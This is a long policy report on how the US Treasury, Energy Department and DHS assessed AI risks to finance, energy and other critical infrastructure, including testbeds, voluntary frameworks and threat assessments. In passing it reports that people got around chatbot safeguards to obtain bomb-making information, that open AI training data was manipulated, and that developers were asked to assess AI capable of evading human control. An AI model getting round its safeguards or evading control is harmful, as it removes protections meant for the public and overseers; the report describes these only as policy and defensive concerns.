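The largest banks could afford to build their own AI. One firm had about 400 employees working on AI to prevent fraud. Smaller firms said they lacked the expertise and computing resources to develop models, so they depended entirely on suppliers. Some had trouble getting even their own data from their core providers, the companies that run a bank's basic systems for deposits, loans and payments.

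Data widened the gap between large and small banks, because fraud-detection models learn from past cases and large banks have many more of them. One large firm trained its models only on its own records and estimated that they had cut fraud by half. Treasury expected criminals blocked by such models to move to smaller institutions, so the drop in fraud at one bank may overstate the benefit to the sector. For example, if a large bank cuts its yearly fraud losses from $100 million to $50 million, but criminals then steal an extra $30 million from small banks, the sector saves only $20 million.

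Several interviewees feared that small institutions would eventually have to merge into large ones. A shared pool of fraud data might help the small ones keep up. Financial companies had shared information about cyberattacks through a central body since 1999, but they shared little about fraud. The American Bankers Association was developing an exchange for fraud data, and Treasury thought the government's own fraud records could add to it. Treasury already had some experience in this area, as one of its bureaus had recovered more than $375 million with the help of AI fraud detection.

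Pooling the data also carries risks, because payment histories reveal a great deal about people's lives. Past fraud cases may overrepresent certain groups, so a model trained on them could learn to treat members of those groups as suspects. Participants suggested removing identifying details and making the models more transparent, which could help with some of these problems.

### Treasury's next steps

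Treasury closed with ten areas for further work:

- a common vocabulary for AI
- help for small institutions
- better sharing of fraud data
- coordination between regulators
- a version of NIST's AI risk framework for finance
- labels showing what data a supplier used to train a model
- research on explaining AI outputs
- staff training
- digital identity
- international cooperation

Some of the promises were fairly concrete. For example, Treasury said it would form an internal team on AI and fraud and help the AI Safety Institute set up a working group for finance. But most were promises to study, discuss or coordinate, generally without a date. The promises make sense as a response to fraud and everyday cyberattacks, but they would do little to prepare for an AI failure at many banks at once.

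At least some of this work continued under the Trump administration. The Department of the Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, has described an executive group on AI that brought together senior people from banks and from federal and state regulators to work on gaps in the sector's use of AI and on practical tools for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The group is a partnership between a committee of financial regulators and the industry council whose paper Treasury had printed in 2024. Treasury had already named the same two bodies as its partners for the common vocabulary and for mapping regulations.

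### The Energy Department turns to research

The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced a summary report on 29 April 2024, about a month after Treasury's. The report, from the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), covered the benefits and risks of AI for energy infrastructure. CESER, which carries out the department's duties as sector risk management agency, presented the assessment as a first step and planned further talks with energy companies about both the benefits and the risks.

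Much of what the Department of Energy has published since then concerns a research program called AI-FORTS. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out three aims: to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, to use AI for defense, and to protect the AI systems that energy companies rely on.

Two of these aims match CISA's categories of attacks using AI and attacks targeting AI systems. The program does not separately address CISA's third category, failures in design and implementation. The department wants AI in energy systems to be "trustworthy, secure, and resilient", and some of its tests cover reliability. But a program organized around attackers could easily neglect a forecasting system that fails in a heat wave without any tampering.

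The program's start date is unclear. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, puts its launch in 2024, but in June 2025 the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still said that CESER "will develop" it. The department may have announced the program well before building much of it.

The aims also changed. One aim in the 2025 budget request was to "secure the energy sector for AI", which seems to have meant supplying data centers reliably. The current version replaces this with protecting the AI that energy companies use, which is closer to what agencies were to examine under the 2023 order. The Department of Energy's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 also has the newer wording.

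Funding for AI-FORTS would be modest. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27 million for CESER's technology development. AI-FORTS would get only part of that, because the same budget line funds research on wildfires, extreme weather, physical attacks on substations and electromagnetic pulses. CESER's total request is about $160 million, 16% less than Congress approved the year before.

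Within its smaller budget, CESER planned to move from "more traditional cybersecurity R&D" toward "focused research on AI dominance" and ways for companies to keep supplying energy while an intruder is inside their systems. The second goal is useful whether or not the intruder used AI. The move away from traditional research is harder to judge, because research on familiar weaknesses is still valuable if AI mainly helps attackers exploit them, as the sector agencies expected in 2024.

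### What Energy is testing

CESER and the national laboratories announced several tools and projects in 2026. In April, the Department of Energy (2026) launched a testbed called Mjölnir with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. FedScoop reported that utilities, grid operators and suppliers could upload AI models to it and attack them to find weaknesses. In July, the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for language models and for AI agents, which can act on their own.

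In August, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* described four new AI-FORTS projects. In September, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) promoted another Sandia project, C2E2.

| Tool or project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Mjölnir | Find weaknesses in AI models meant for energy operations, planning and grid management |
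| Stormbreaker | Test language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial controls |
| STAISYS | Simulate attacks on AI built into energy systems and measure the effects |
| CyPhyAI | Choose and coordinate responses to attacks on computers and physical equipment |
| CALYPSO | Detect attacks and explain their causes to human operators |
| GANDALF | Use language models to spot unusual patterns in grid data |
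| C2E2 | Detect cyber threats to the grid and locate their source |

STAISYS comes closest to filling the gap that GAO found in the sector assessments. Its researchers plan to simulate attacks on a large scale and use statistics to measure the effects and the uncertainty. They could find, for example, that a certain attack on a forecasting system succeeds in 30 of 100 trials and causes a shortage in five. An agency could then estimate how likely the attack is to do harm once someone tries it, but not how many people will try. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study of cyber risk also disagreed most on that kind of question.

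According to ExecutiveGov, the department credits C2E2 with cutting the time to prepare energy data from about two months to a few hours, and with 95% accuracy in detecting and locating threats. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks were in the tests. Suppose a utility checks 10,000 events, ten of which are attacks, and the system classifies 95% of attacks and 95% of normal events correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the attacks but also raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 50 would be real, and staff might soon start ignoring the alarms. The system may well do better in practice, but the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell.

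CyPhyAI deals most directly with severe failure. Sandia wants to use it to learn how the grid's computers and physical equipment depend on each other, and to prevent an attack from causing a chain of outages. The system might recommend responses to human operators or carry them out itself. An automatic response could stop an outage from spreading before a person understands the problem. But Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about AI in large cascades also applies here, so it would be sensible to test the system in simulated cascades before deciding how much it may do alone.

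The two departments approached their sectors very differently:

| | Finance: Treasury's 2024 report | Energy: AI-FORTS |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Interviews with companies and other organizations | Research projects and simulated attacks |
| Worst case considered | Large frauds and the decline of small banks, with financial stability left out | Cascading power outages |
| Estimate of likelihood | Words such as "likely" for broad trends | None for real attacks, though STAISYS aims to measure the effects of simulated ones |
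| Recommended or planned action | Share data, improve security and coordinate regulators | Test AI models and develop tools for detection and response |

Interviews were a quick way to learn what banks worried about, and Treasury had only 150 days. Simulations take longer, but they can reveal weaknesses that no company knows it has. Sandia has described the goals of its four new projects but has not yet reported any findings.

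### Suppliers that many companies share

Treasury described how banks relied on AI suppliers but did not analyze the problem of shared suppliers. Many banks of all sizes bought at least some of their AI tools for security or fraud detection. Many also said that their suppliers used AI from another company, which Treasury called a "fourth party". Treasury warned that these layers made it increasingly hard for a bank to know where its data went and what AI it was using.

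Suppose that 300 small banks buy fraud detection from three suppliers, all of which built their products on the same AI model. The model's developer releases a faulty update, and the products start blocking legitimate payments. Customers of all 300 banks are unable to pay their bills, even though the banks thought the three products were independent. Some customers may panic and try to withdraw their money.

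Treasury expressly left financial stability out of the report, so the report does not work through a case like a run on the banks. Treasury did note that a council of US regulators had already identified AI as a potential vulnerability in the financial system, and it expected the Financial Stability Board, an international body, to update its own assessment by the end of 2024.

For the time being, Treasury left each bank to manage its own suppliers. It suggested that banks ask suppliers which outside AI models their products contain. This is useful, but each bank learns only about its own position. Someone would have to collect the answers from all 300 banks to discover that they depend on one model. Treasury's ten next steps include labels for training data but no central record of which institutions use which models.

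The Energy Department's CyTRICS program, which picks out important components of energy control systems and tests them for weaknesses, could serve as a starting point. CESER wants to expand the program's testing capacity by 10% a year. Mjölnir could do something similar for AI. If a supplier tests a model there and corrects a flaw before selling the model to 50 utilities, all 50 benefit. But a test of one model doesn't show how many utilities rely on it, or whether they could cope if it failed everywhere on the same day. Finding that out is not a stated goal of any of Sandia's four new projects. CyPhyAI is meant to stop cascades that begin with an attack, but a faulty product could start one without an attack.

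AI systems from different suppliers can also fail together if they learned from similar data. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), of the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory, write in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that data centers and new consumer and industrial choices are making grid planning based on relatively predictable demand less suitable. If several suppliers train their forecasting models on demand from before this change, the models may all underestimate the same peak, so buying from two suppliers as a precaution may not protect a grid operator.

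## What did DHS advise operators and AI developers to do?

DHS advised infrastructure operators to list the AI systems they used, test them regularly, and keep people involved in important decisions. It advised AI developers to check their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of the riskiest ones. DHS gave this advice in guidelines for operators in April 2024 and in a broader framework that November. Neither was binding, and there is little public evidence of what companies did with them.

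### The April 2024 guidelines

CISA led the work on the guidelines, which run to 28 pages, and built them around the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Reed, in *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, describes at least one practical step under each:

- Govern: write policies and procedures that cover an AI system's whole life.
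- Map: make an inventory of current and proposed uses of AI, and record the risks of each.
- Measure: develop tests suited to the operator's own systems, and keep running them to find errors and security flaws.
- Manage: regularly set aside resources for safeguards against the risks found.

Operators should also set up procedures for reporting AI security risks and find out where they depend on AI vendors, according to FedScoop's *CISA unveils guidelines for AI and critical infrastructure*.

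Much of this advice came from the sector assessments. Industrial Cyber reports that the sector agencies had suggested familiar measures, such as staff training, supplier checks and incident response plans. They also suggested measures specific to AI, such as checking the data and models and having people oversee automated processes.

In the "manage" step, DHS told operators to deal with their most important risks first, but GAO later found that none of the sector assessments had fully evaluated the level of risk. DHS therefore had little basis for telling a water utility or a hospital where to start. Instead, it told operators to consider their own circumstances, which is sensible advice but harder to follow for an operator with no AI specialists.

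Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, called the guidelines useful but wanted "concrete technical guidance" such as configuration checklists and code samples, according to SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA’s new AI guidelines*. The sector agencies could have written a checklist for each of the 16 sectors, since a single one would hardly suit them all.

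The guidelines also did not specify how operators and AI vendors should divide the work. Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* quotes advice that operators work with vendors to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly". DHS tried to be more specific in November, with help from a new advisory board.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the AI Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024, three days before DHS published the guidelines. The 2023 order had required him to set it up. He chaired the board and chose its 22 original members himself, according to McKay in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*.

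The board's members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Fortune (2024) also lists the heads of Delta Air Lines and the defense company Northrop Grumman, the governor of Maryland, and the mayor of Seattle. Civil rights leaders and academics, such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, served too. By November the board had 23 members, and at least 14 of those who served on it ran companies.

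At the board's first meeting, in May, members complained that there was no common approach to deploying AI and that companies were reluctant to share information within their industries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. The board also saw a need for guidance on what each kind of organization in the AI supply chain should do. DHS wrote that guidance in consultation with the board, whose duties were "solely advisory in nature", and published it on 14 November as the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

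CCStartup reports that the number of technology executives among the members drew criticism. The obvious concern is that companies were helping to decide what the government would ask of them. A DHS notice (2024) specified that members would serve as representatives, not as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. Representatives speak for an interest, so DHS was openly asking for industry's view. The notice also required a balanced membership.

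Mayorkas defended the board's makeup by arguing that infrastructure security is a shared responsibility. He told reporters he had wanted leaders from every part of the system and that industry had been "very, very helpful" in making the advice practical, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. That is a good reason to include companies, but it does not explain why they needed a majority.

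Some of the framework's wording is lenient toward developers. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reports that the framework advises developers to label AI-generated content where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable". This wording alone does not show that the board weakened the framework, because officials often write advice this way without any pressure from companies.

DailyAI pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose companies both favored open models, were not on the board. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out "social media companies". This is an odd explanation, because Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. More members who favored open models might have helped, because some of the advice works only if the developer can see how people use its model. A developer cannot watch for suspicious activity on a model that a utility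 has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

### Five groups and their responsibilities

DHS divided the framework's advice among five groups. The table summarizes this advice and is based mainly on Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and an account by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

| Group | What DHS asked of it |
|---|---|
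| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centers, watch for unusual activity, and give customers a way to report problems |
| AI developers | Design for security from the start, test models for dangerous capabilities, bias and failures, protect privacy, and support independent assessments of higher-risk models |
| Infrastructure operators | Evaluate risks when buying AI, protect customer data, provide human oversight, tell the public how they use AI, and monitor its performance |
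| Civil society, including universities | Help write standards, study how to test AI for infrastructure, and inform policymakers and the public |
| Public sector | Respond to emergencies, advance standards through law and regulation, fund research, and avoid discriminatory uses of AI |

DHS and the board also ranked possible harms on four levels, by scale and severity. The lowest is damage to a single facility or company that affects local people. The second is harm to a whole sector, and the third is harm that crosses sectors, such as a cyberattack on information technology that cuts off other services. The highest level, "nationally significant", includes AI that causes widespread harm to safety or gives major help with weapons, including CBRN weapons.

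This ranking partly fills a gap in CISA's earlier analysis by listing harms that spread between sectors, but it still leaves out likelihood.

### What developers should do about dangerous capabilities

Alston & Bird gives the most detailed account of this advice. DHS asked developers to adopt and follow a strategy for identifying capabilities in autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, and cybersecurity, as well as any other capability that could affect infrastructure when someone uses the model in a high-risk setting.

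The sciences and cybersecurity cover the dangers that the 2023 order required agencies to assess. Autonomous activity is less expected, because the order had not assigned any agency to assess AI that evades human control. In the framework, DHS left that assessment to the developers.

DHS was less clear about what a developer should do after finding such a capability. Baker McKenzie lists general steps: managing access to the model according to its risk, telling others about the risks, addressing them, and supporting independent assessments. The law firms' summaries mention no threshold above which a developer should delay or cancel a release, although CWMD's April report had called for danger thresholds for chatbots' answers.

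The leading developers had already made similar promises to the White House in 2023, so little in the framework was probably new to them. It may have been more useful to smaller developers that had made no such promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sat on the board, praised the framework's attention to testing, which he included among the "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". He was endorsing the subject more than committing to any particular action.

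### A water utility buys an AI tool

A hypothetical example shows how the responsibilities fit together. A utility that serves 40,000 people buys an AI tool to set the chlorine dose in its drinking water. A small software company sells the tool, which it built on a large AI developer's general model. The tool runs in a cloud provider's data center.

Before the purchase, the utility should evaluate the risks of using AI for this job, and the seller should give it enough information to do so. Once the tool is running, the cloud provider should protect the data center and watch for intruders, and the developer and the seller should look for unusual behavior in the AI. The utility should test the tool periodically, keep a backup, and include AI in its incident response plans.

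Then the developer updates its general model. After a storm, muddy river water enters the plant, and the updated tool adds too little chlorine for six hours. Each party could claim to have followed the advice. The developer tested the update for general reliability but not for water treatment. The seller tested its tool before the sale but not after the update. The utility's last test was three months earlier. The cloud provider noticed nothing because its computers were working normally.

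DHS's definition of AI developers is part of the problem. Baker McKenzie quotes it as organizations that "develop, train, and/or enable access to AI models or applications", which covers both the maker of the general model and the seller of the chlorine tool. The two share one list of duties, and the public summaries contain no rule for dividing it between them. The utility could specify who does what in a contract, as the April guidelines suggest, but a small utility may lack the bargaining power to get good terms.

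DHS's advice on human oversight is also unclear. It asked operators to arrange "appropriate human involvement" in consequential decisions, according to Alston & Bird. If an employee had to approve every change in the dose, there would be little point in buying the tool. It might be better to let the AI choose a dose within fixed limits and have a separate chlorine sensor alert the staff if the water falls outside the safe range. The sensor would have caught this failure within minutes, whoever was to blame, but the utility would have to think of adding one and pay for it.

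Later advice has dealt with part of this problem. GovWin's *CISA's Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way* describes CISA guidance that companies buying AI for industrial control systems should require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* recommends such lists to water utilities so that they can see which outside services and models they depend on. A list would at least have shown the utility that its chlorine tool relied on another company's model.

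### What "voluntary" meant

Both documents were voluntary, but Baker McKenzie expected the framework to influence industry standards. Voluntary advice can become harder to ignore in this way, for instance if large customers write it into their contracts.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires companies to assess risks, keep results traceable and provide human oversight when AI is a safety component in critical infrastructure. Those duties had not yet taken effect when DHS published its framework, but Morrison Foerster contrasts Europe's legal requirements with the recommendations in the United States.

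The 2023 order provided a way to turn advice into rules, but only for the April guidelines. It gave the White House until 23 December 2024 to take steps to make them mandatory, and encouraged independent regulators to consider doing so in their own fields. No such rule appears to have come out before the order was revoked, four weeks after the deadline.

Regulators would have had to rewrite much of the text to make it enforceable. An inspector can check whether a utility has followed the guidelines' recommendation to inventory its AI systems, but not whether it has followed the one to "embrace radical transparency".

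Less than six weeks before the December deadline, Mayorkas was presenting the framework partly as an alternative to regulation. GovTech's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that he said wide adoption might delay or prevent premature rules that could "suffocate our inventiveness". This gave companies a reason to adopt the framework that had little to do with safety. However, the framework itself encourages public bodies to use laws and regulations to advance AI standards. The two positions are compatible if he meant only rules written before anyone knew which practices worked.

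### Evidence of adoption

On the day DHS published the framework, Mayorkas told reporters that all 23 board members supported it and that he expected them to put it into practice and persuade others to do the same.

The advice seems to have circulated. DHS (2024) cited the April guidelines in its June 2024 priorities for infrastructure security. Five days after the framework came out, WaterISAC, the water industry's security information center, urged utilities that use AI to review it (*DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, 2024). Baker McKenzie advised companies to compare it with their existing practices. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page still listed the framework in October 2025, nine months after the revocation.

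None of this shows that any operator tested a system it would not have tested anyway. DHS could have used the yearly sector assessments to ask operators which recommended steps they had taken.

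## What do the Homeland Threat Assessments say about AI?

In its Homeland Threat Assessments, DHS treats AI as a tool that makes known adversaries more effective, not as a catastrophic threat in its own right. Its evidence is best on foreign propaganda, more limited on cyberattacks, and very limited on weapons. The latest published edition dates from October 2024, and DHS appears to have released none since President Trump returned to office. A bill that would require yearly DHS assessments of how terrorists use AI has been pending in the Senate since November 2025.

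### Who writes the assessments, and for whom

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis at DHS writes the Homeland Threat Assessment. The office is part of the US intelligence community, and its particular job is to supply intelligence to state and local governments and to private companies. It draws on the rest of the department, other intelligence agencies and outside partners. When the 2024 edition came out, Secretary Mayorkas called it a "publicly available resource" for state and local authorities, companies and nonprofits, according to the department's *DHS Continues to See High Risk of Foreign and Domestic Terrorism*.

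DHS names each Homeland Threat Assessment for the year ahead, so the 2024 edition appeared in September 2023 and the 2025 edition on 2 October 2024. Both cover the "most direct, pressing threats" over roughly the next twelve months, in four sections: public safety, border and immigration, critical infrastructure, and economic security.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, publishes a separate document called the Annual Threat Assessment. It presents the agencies' collective view and covers threats to American interests "anywhere in the world". ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) is intended for policymakers, the military and domestic law enforcement. A hospital trying to anticipate next year's criminal cyberattacks would probably get more from the DHS document.

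DHS first published a Homeland Threat Assessment in 2020, when some already doubted the office's independence. *Failure to Protect* (2026), from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reports that a whistleblower said DHS leaders had told the office to play down white supremacist violence and play up the threat from the left-wing movement Antifa, to match the president's rhetoric. The allegation was not about AI, but it is a reason to be cautious about how DHS ranks threats.

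### Propaganda and elections

The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023) mentions AI most often in connection with foreign influence. DHS thought AI tools would "probably" help hostile states produce better text, images and audio at low cost. More natural English would make these states' messages more credible, and a chatbot could write as many as they wanted.

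DHS gave two examples from 2023. In April, a news site under Chinese government control used a generative AI platform to push a false claim that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons for use against China. In June, a social media account of the Russian broadcaster RT shared an AI-generated video that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. DHS added that hundreds of websites had used a chatbot to write content, some of it false or misleading.

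The examples show that states or their media had started using AI, but not that it helped them. The Kazakhstan story had already circulated without AI, and DHS did not estimate how many Americans saw or believed either item. It described Russia's use of new AI as limited to "select cases". For the 2024 election, DHS judged Russia, China and Iran "likely" to use AI to improve the quality and reach of their influence campaigns, which is a forecast of their actions rather than of any effect on votes.

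DHS analysts also discussed the election in a separate assessment, which ABC News obtained in May 2024. Margolin and Pezenik (2024) reported in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* that the department considered the danger from AI real and serious.

In the 2025 edition, DHS expected China and Russia to "continue" using generative AI to widen their influence campaigns, according to MeriTalk, because AI required less technical skill and made it easier to tailor messages to an audience. The Iran Primer, a reference site, reports that DHS also found Iran had used AI and advanced cyberattacks to interfere in the 2024 election. Press accounts of this edition give much more detail about how states used AI than about what they achieved with it.

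### Cyberattacks

DHS was worried about cyberattacks on infrastructure well before chatbots were common. Defense Daily's *DHS Releases First Homeland Threat Assessment* reports that the 2020 edition listed seven categories of threat, in no order of priority, starting with cyber threats. DHS already considered Russia able to disrupt or damage critical infrastructure networks. In later editions, DHS therefore had to explain what AI added to this existing threat.

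The 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment describes hackers' use of AI differently in its infrastructure chapter and its executive summary. In the chapter, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that hackers "have begun testing" malware developed with AI, and software written with its help, against targets such as pipelines and railways. It added that these technologies had "the potential" to make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. In the summary, it wrote that hackers use AI to develop tools that "allow them to compromise more victims". Someone who read only the summary would think AI had already increased the number of victims. The chapter doesn't support that, and it names no attack whose outcome depended on AI.

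For 2025, DHS expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to write malware, find weaknesses and deceive people, according to MeriTalk. It thought AI was already cutting the time and money needed to write fraudulent emails and scan for vulnerabilities, and suggested that organizations automate more of their defenses in response. "Incrementally" seems to fit the evidence of the time better than the 2024 summary does. But the forecast covered only 2025, and DHS never published the next edition, which should have updated it.

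Neither forecast included a figure for how much harm AI would add, although the Department of Homeland Security gave figures for other threats in the 2024 edition. It counted more than 100,000 deaths from drug overdoses in a year, 21 deaths in three attacks by domestic extremists since January 2022, and over $2.7 billion in losses from email hacking schemes in 2022. DHS could have used numbers like these to make a rough estimate for AI. For example, if AI made the email schemes 10% more profitable, the extra losses would be about $270 million a year. Readers could have seen from such an estimate that the added losses would be large, but a crime problem rather than a catastrophe.

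### Extremists and weapons

The 2024 edition's chapter on terrorism does not mention AI, even where it describes some racist extremists putting out better videos and magazines online. DHS expected violent extremists to keep using weapons that are easy to obtain and operate.

DHS was taking the subject more seriously by May 2024, when it joined the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center in issuing a note for first responders. The note, *Violent Extremists' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described how extremists were looking for ways to exploit the technology. The 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment covered extremists' use of AI directly. DHS expected both foreign terrorist groups and domestic extremists to use it "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment", as quoted by MeriTalk.

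DHS also reported in the 2025 edition that people had found ways around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving out dangerous information, such as instructions for making a bomb. This is stronger evidence than a forecast because it describes something people had already done, but it does not show that anyone built a better bomb that way.

The evidence on recruitment has grown since then. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported in late 2025 that the Islamic State had made fake audio of its leaders reciting scripture and used AI to translate its messages quickly. House members had heard that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda were holding AI workshops for supporters. Experts still regarded the groups' more advanced plans as "aspirational" and thought the groups were behind China, Russia and Iran.

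The 2024 edition has one sentence about AI and chemical or biological weapons, in a box on CBRN threats. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the growing use of AI in science, especially biotechnology, "raises the potential" for people to create new chemical compounds that endanger public health, deliberately or by accident. The department gave no example and did not say who might create such compounds. In the same box, it judged that deliberate use of CBRN threats against the United States would "likely be limited" in the coming year.

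In the next year's edition, DHS may have shifted its emphasis from the invention of new compounds to the help AI might give people who lack expertise. UNB says the "recent" Homeland Threat Assessment highlighted the risk that extremists could use AI to make up for gaps in their technical knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. It does not name the edition, but the 2025 one was the latest that DHS had published. Concern about such help is much closer to what CWMD had told President Biden in April 2024, though the two offices could have reached it separately.

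### Why AI appears only as an aid

The 2024 edition introduces AI in the same paragraph as climate change and natural disasters, as one of several things that could "compound" other threats. The equivalent paragraph in the 2025 edition mentions only "technological advances", and the executive summary, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by the Department of Homeland Security* (2025), never names AI. DHS had more to say about AI in the body of that edition, so the omission from the summary doesn't show that the department had lost interest.

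The design of the assessments explains much of this. DHS organizes them around its own missions and the people who threaten those missions, which leaves little room for dangers that don't involve an attacker. An intruder tampering with a water utility's AI would belong in the infrastructure chapter, but the same system adding the wrong dose of chlorine after a faulty update has no obvious place, even though the harm to customers could be the same. CISA's category of failures in design and implementation was meant for this kind of accident, but it was part of a different exercise.

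The Homeland Threat Assessment also covers only the coming year. In May 2024, Callahan had put the risk of someone turning a digital design into a weapon three to five years away. If she was right, DHS could correctly leave AI-designed weapons out of its list of pressing threats for 2025, and do the same every year until the danger was close. That is acceptable if another assessment covers later years, but someone who read only this one would get no early warning.

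DHS came closest to treating AI itself as a hazard in a remark about training data. The 2025 edition, as quoted by MeriTalk, described people who had manipulated the open data that AI models learn from. DHS thought this could lead to biased or wrong outputs, and that it showed "the potential hazard of integrating AI into critical systems and operations". The remark is about deliberate manipulation, but the warning also applies to unintended errors.

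The economic sections have a different gap. The 2024 edition described how China acquires American technology through hacking, research partnerships, students and its own licensing rules, but did not mention AI as a tool for any of this or AI models as a target for theft. The 2025 summary again put China first among economic threats and named theft of technology and trade secrets, without singling out AI. Yet months earlier, CWMD had urged developers to protect their models' weights from theft. A stolen model is an economic loss for the company that spent heavily to train it, and it could give the thief a version without safeguards, so this kind of theft seems to belong in the assessments.

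### No published edition since October 2024

As of 17 March 2026, DHS had not published a Homeland Threat Assessment in Trump's second term, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026), which credits the Washington Post with noticing first. *Donald Trump Has Made the U.S. Vulnerable to Attacks in the Homeland*, a page from National Security Action, an advocacy group critical of the president, makes the same point. There is no sign of a new edition in the months that followed, and at the end of July 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee was still citing the October 2024 edition.

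In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that the yearly Homeland Threat Assessment would replace its bulletins as the main regular description of the terrorism threat. It would keep the bulletins for specific or imminent dangers and changes in the threat level. By March 2026, the public had neither a current assessment nor a current bulletin. The last bulletin, on the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, had expired in September 2025, and DHS issued no new one after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the lack of a bulletin "baffling". The department replied that federal law enforcement was still passing critical intelligence to local officials. That may be true, but it doesn't help companies or members of the public who don't receive that intelligence.

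DHS staff did write at least a draft of a 2026 edition. The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a copy marked "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information. His *Leaked Doc* describes a draft that keeps the four familiar sections and focuses most on domestic extremists. DHS analysts were especially concerned about "mass casualty attacks and targeted violence" in the coming year. They considered foreign groups such as the Islamic State less capable than before, but thought the threat from Americans inspired by such groups was at its highest in five years.

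It is not publicly known what, if anything, the draft says about AI. Klippenstein mentions cyber threats, small drones, technology transfer and theft of intellectual property, which could all easily involve AI, but he doesn't mention AI. He was writing about domestic terrorism and covered the other topics in one sentence, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the draft discusses AI. The draft's priorities make the question more important, because lone attackers may gain more from a chatbot than a state would.

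It is also unclear why the draft remained unpublished. A lack of staff might have contributed, since the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee says DHS has removed more than 1,300 people who worked on terrorism. But the committee's report is openly hostile to the administration, and analysts had evidently finished enough of the draft for someone to leak it. The facts would fit at least as well if senior officials had decided not to publish it.

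ODNI released its Annual Threat Assessment on schedule on 18 March 2026, one day after The Independent's story. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reports that the agencies treated AI and quantum computing as central to national security and presented China as the main competitor. This view of AI as a source of national power is more useful to someone who sets export controls than to a county sheriff or a water utility.

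### A bill to require yearly assessments

August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in the House on 27 February 2025. The bill would require DHS, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to send Congress an assessment of terrorism risks from generative AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law and then every year for five years.

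The version that passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1736* (2025), requires DHS to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which "a foreign terrorist organization or individual" used or tried to use generative AI. These include attempts to spread extremist messages and recruit people, and to get better at developing or deploying CBRN weapons. AGORA's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the bill as introduced would also have required DHS to publish its assessments.

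The draft bill that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) circulated in February was about threats from "terrorist organizations" that use AI. Lawmakers widened this to any use of generative AI "for terrorism" in the text the House passed. The change is sensible because DHS has said for years that lone offenders and small groups are the most likely to attack.

The House committee approved the bill 21 to 0, according to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) projected that the bill would not affect direct spending or revenue over ten years. The House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day. LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* shows no action since.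 The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

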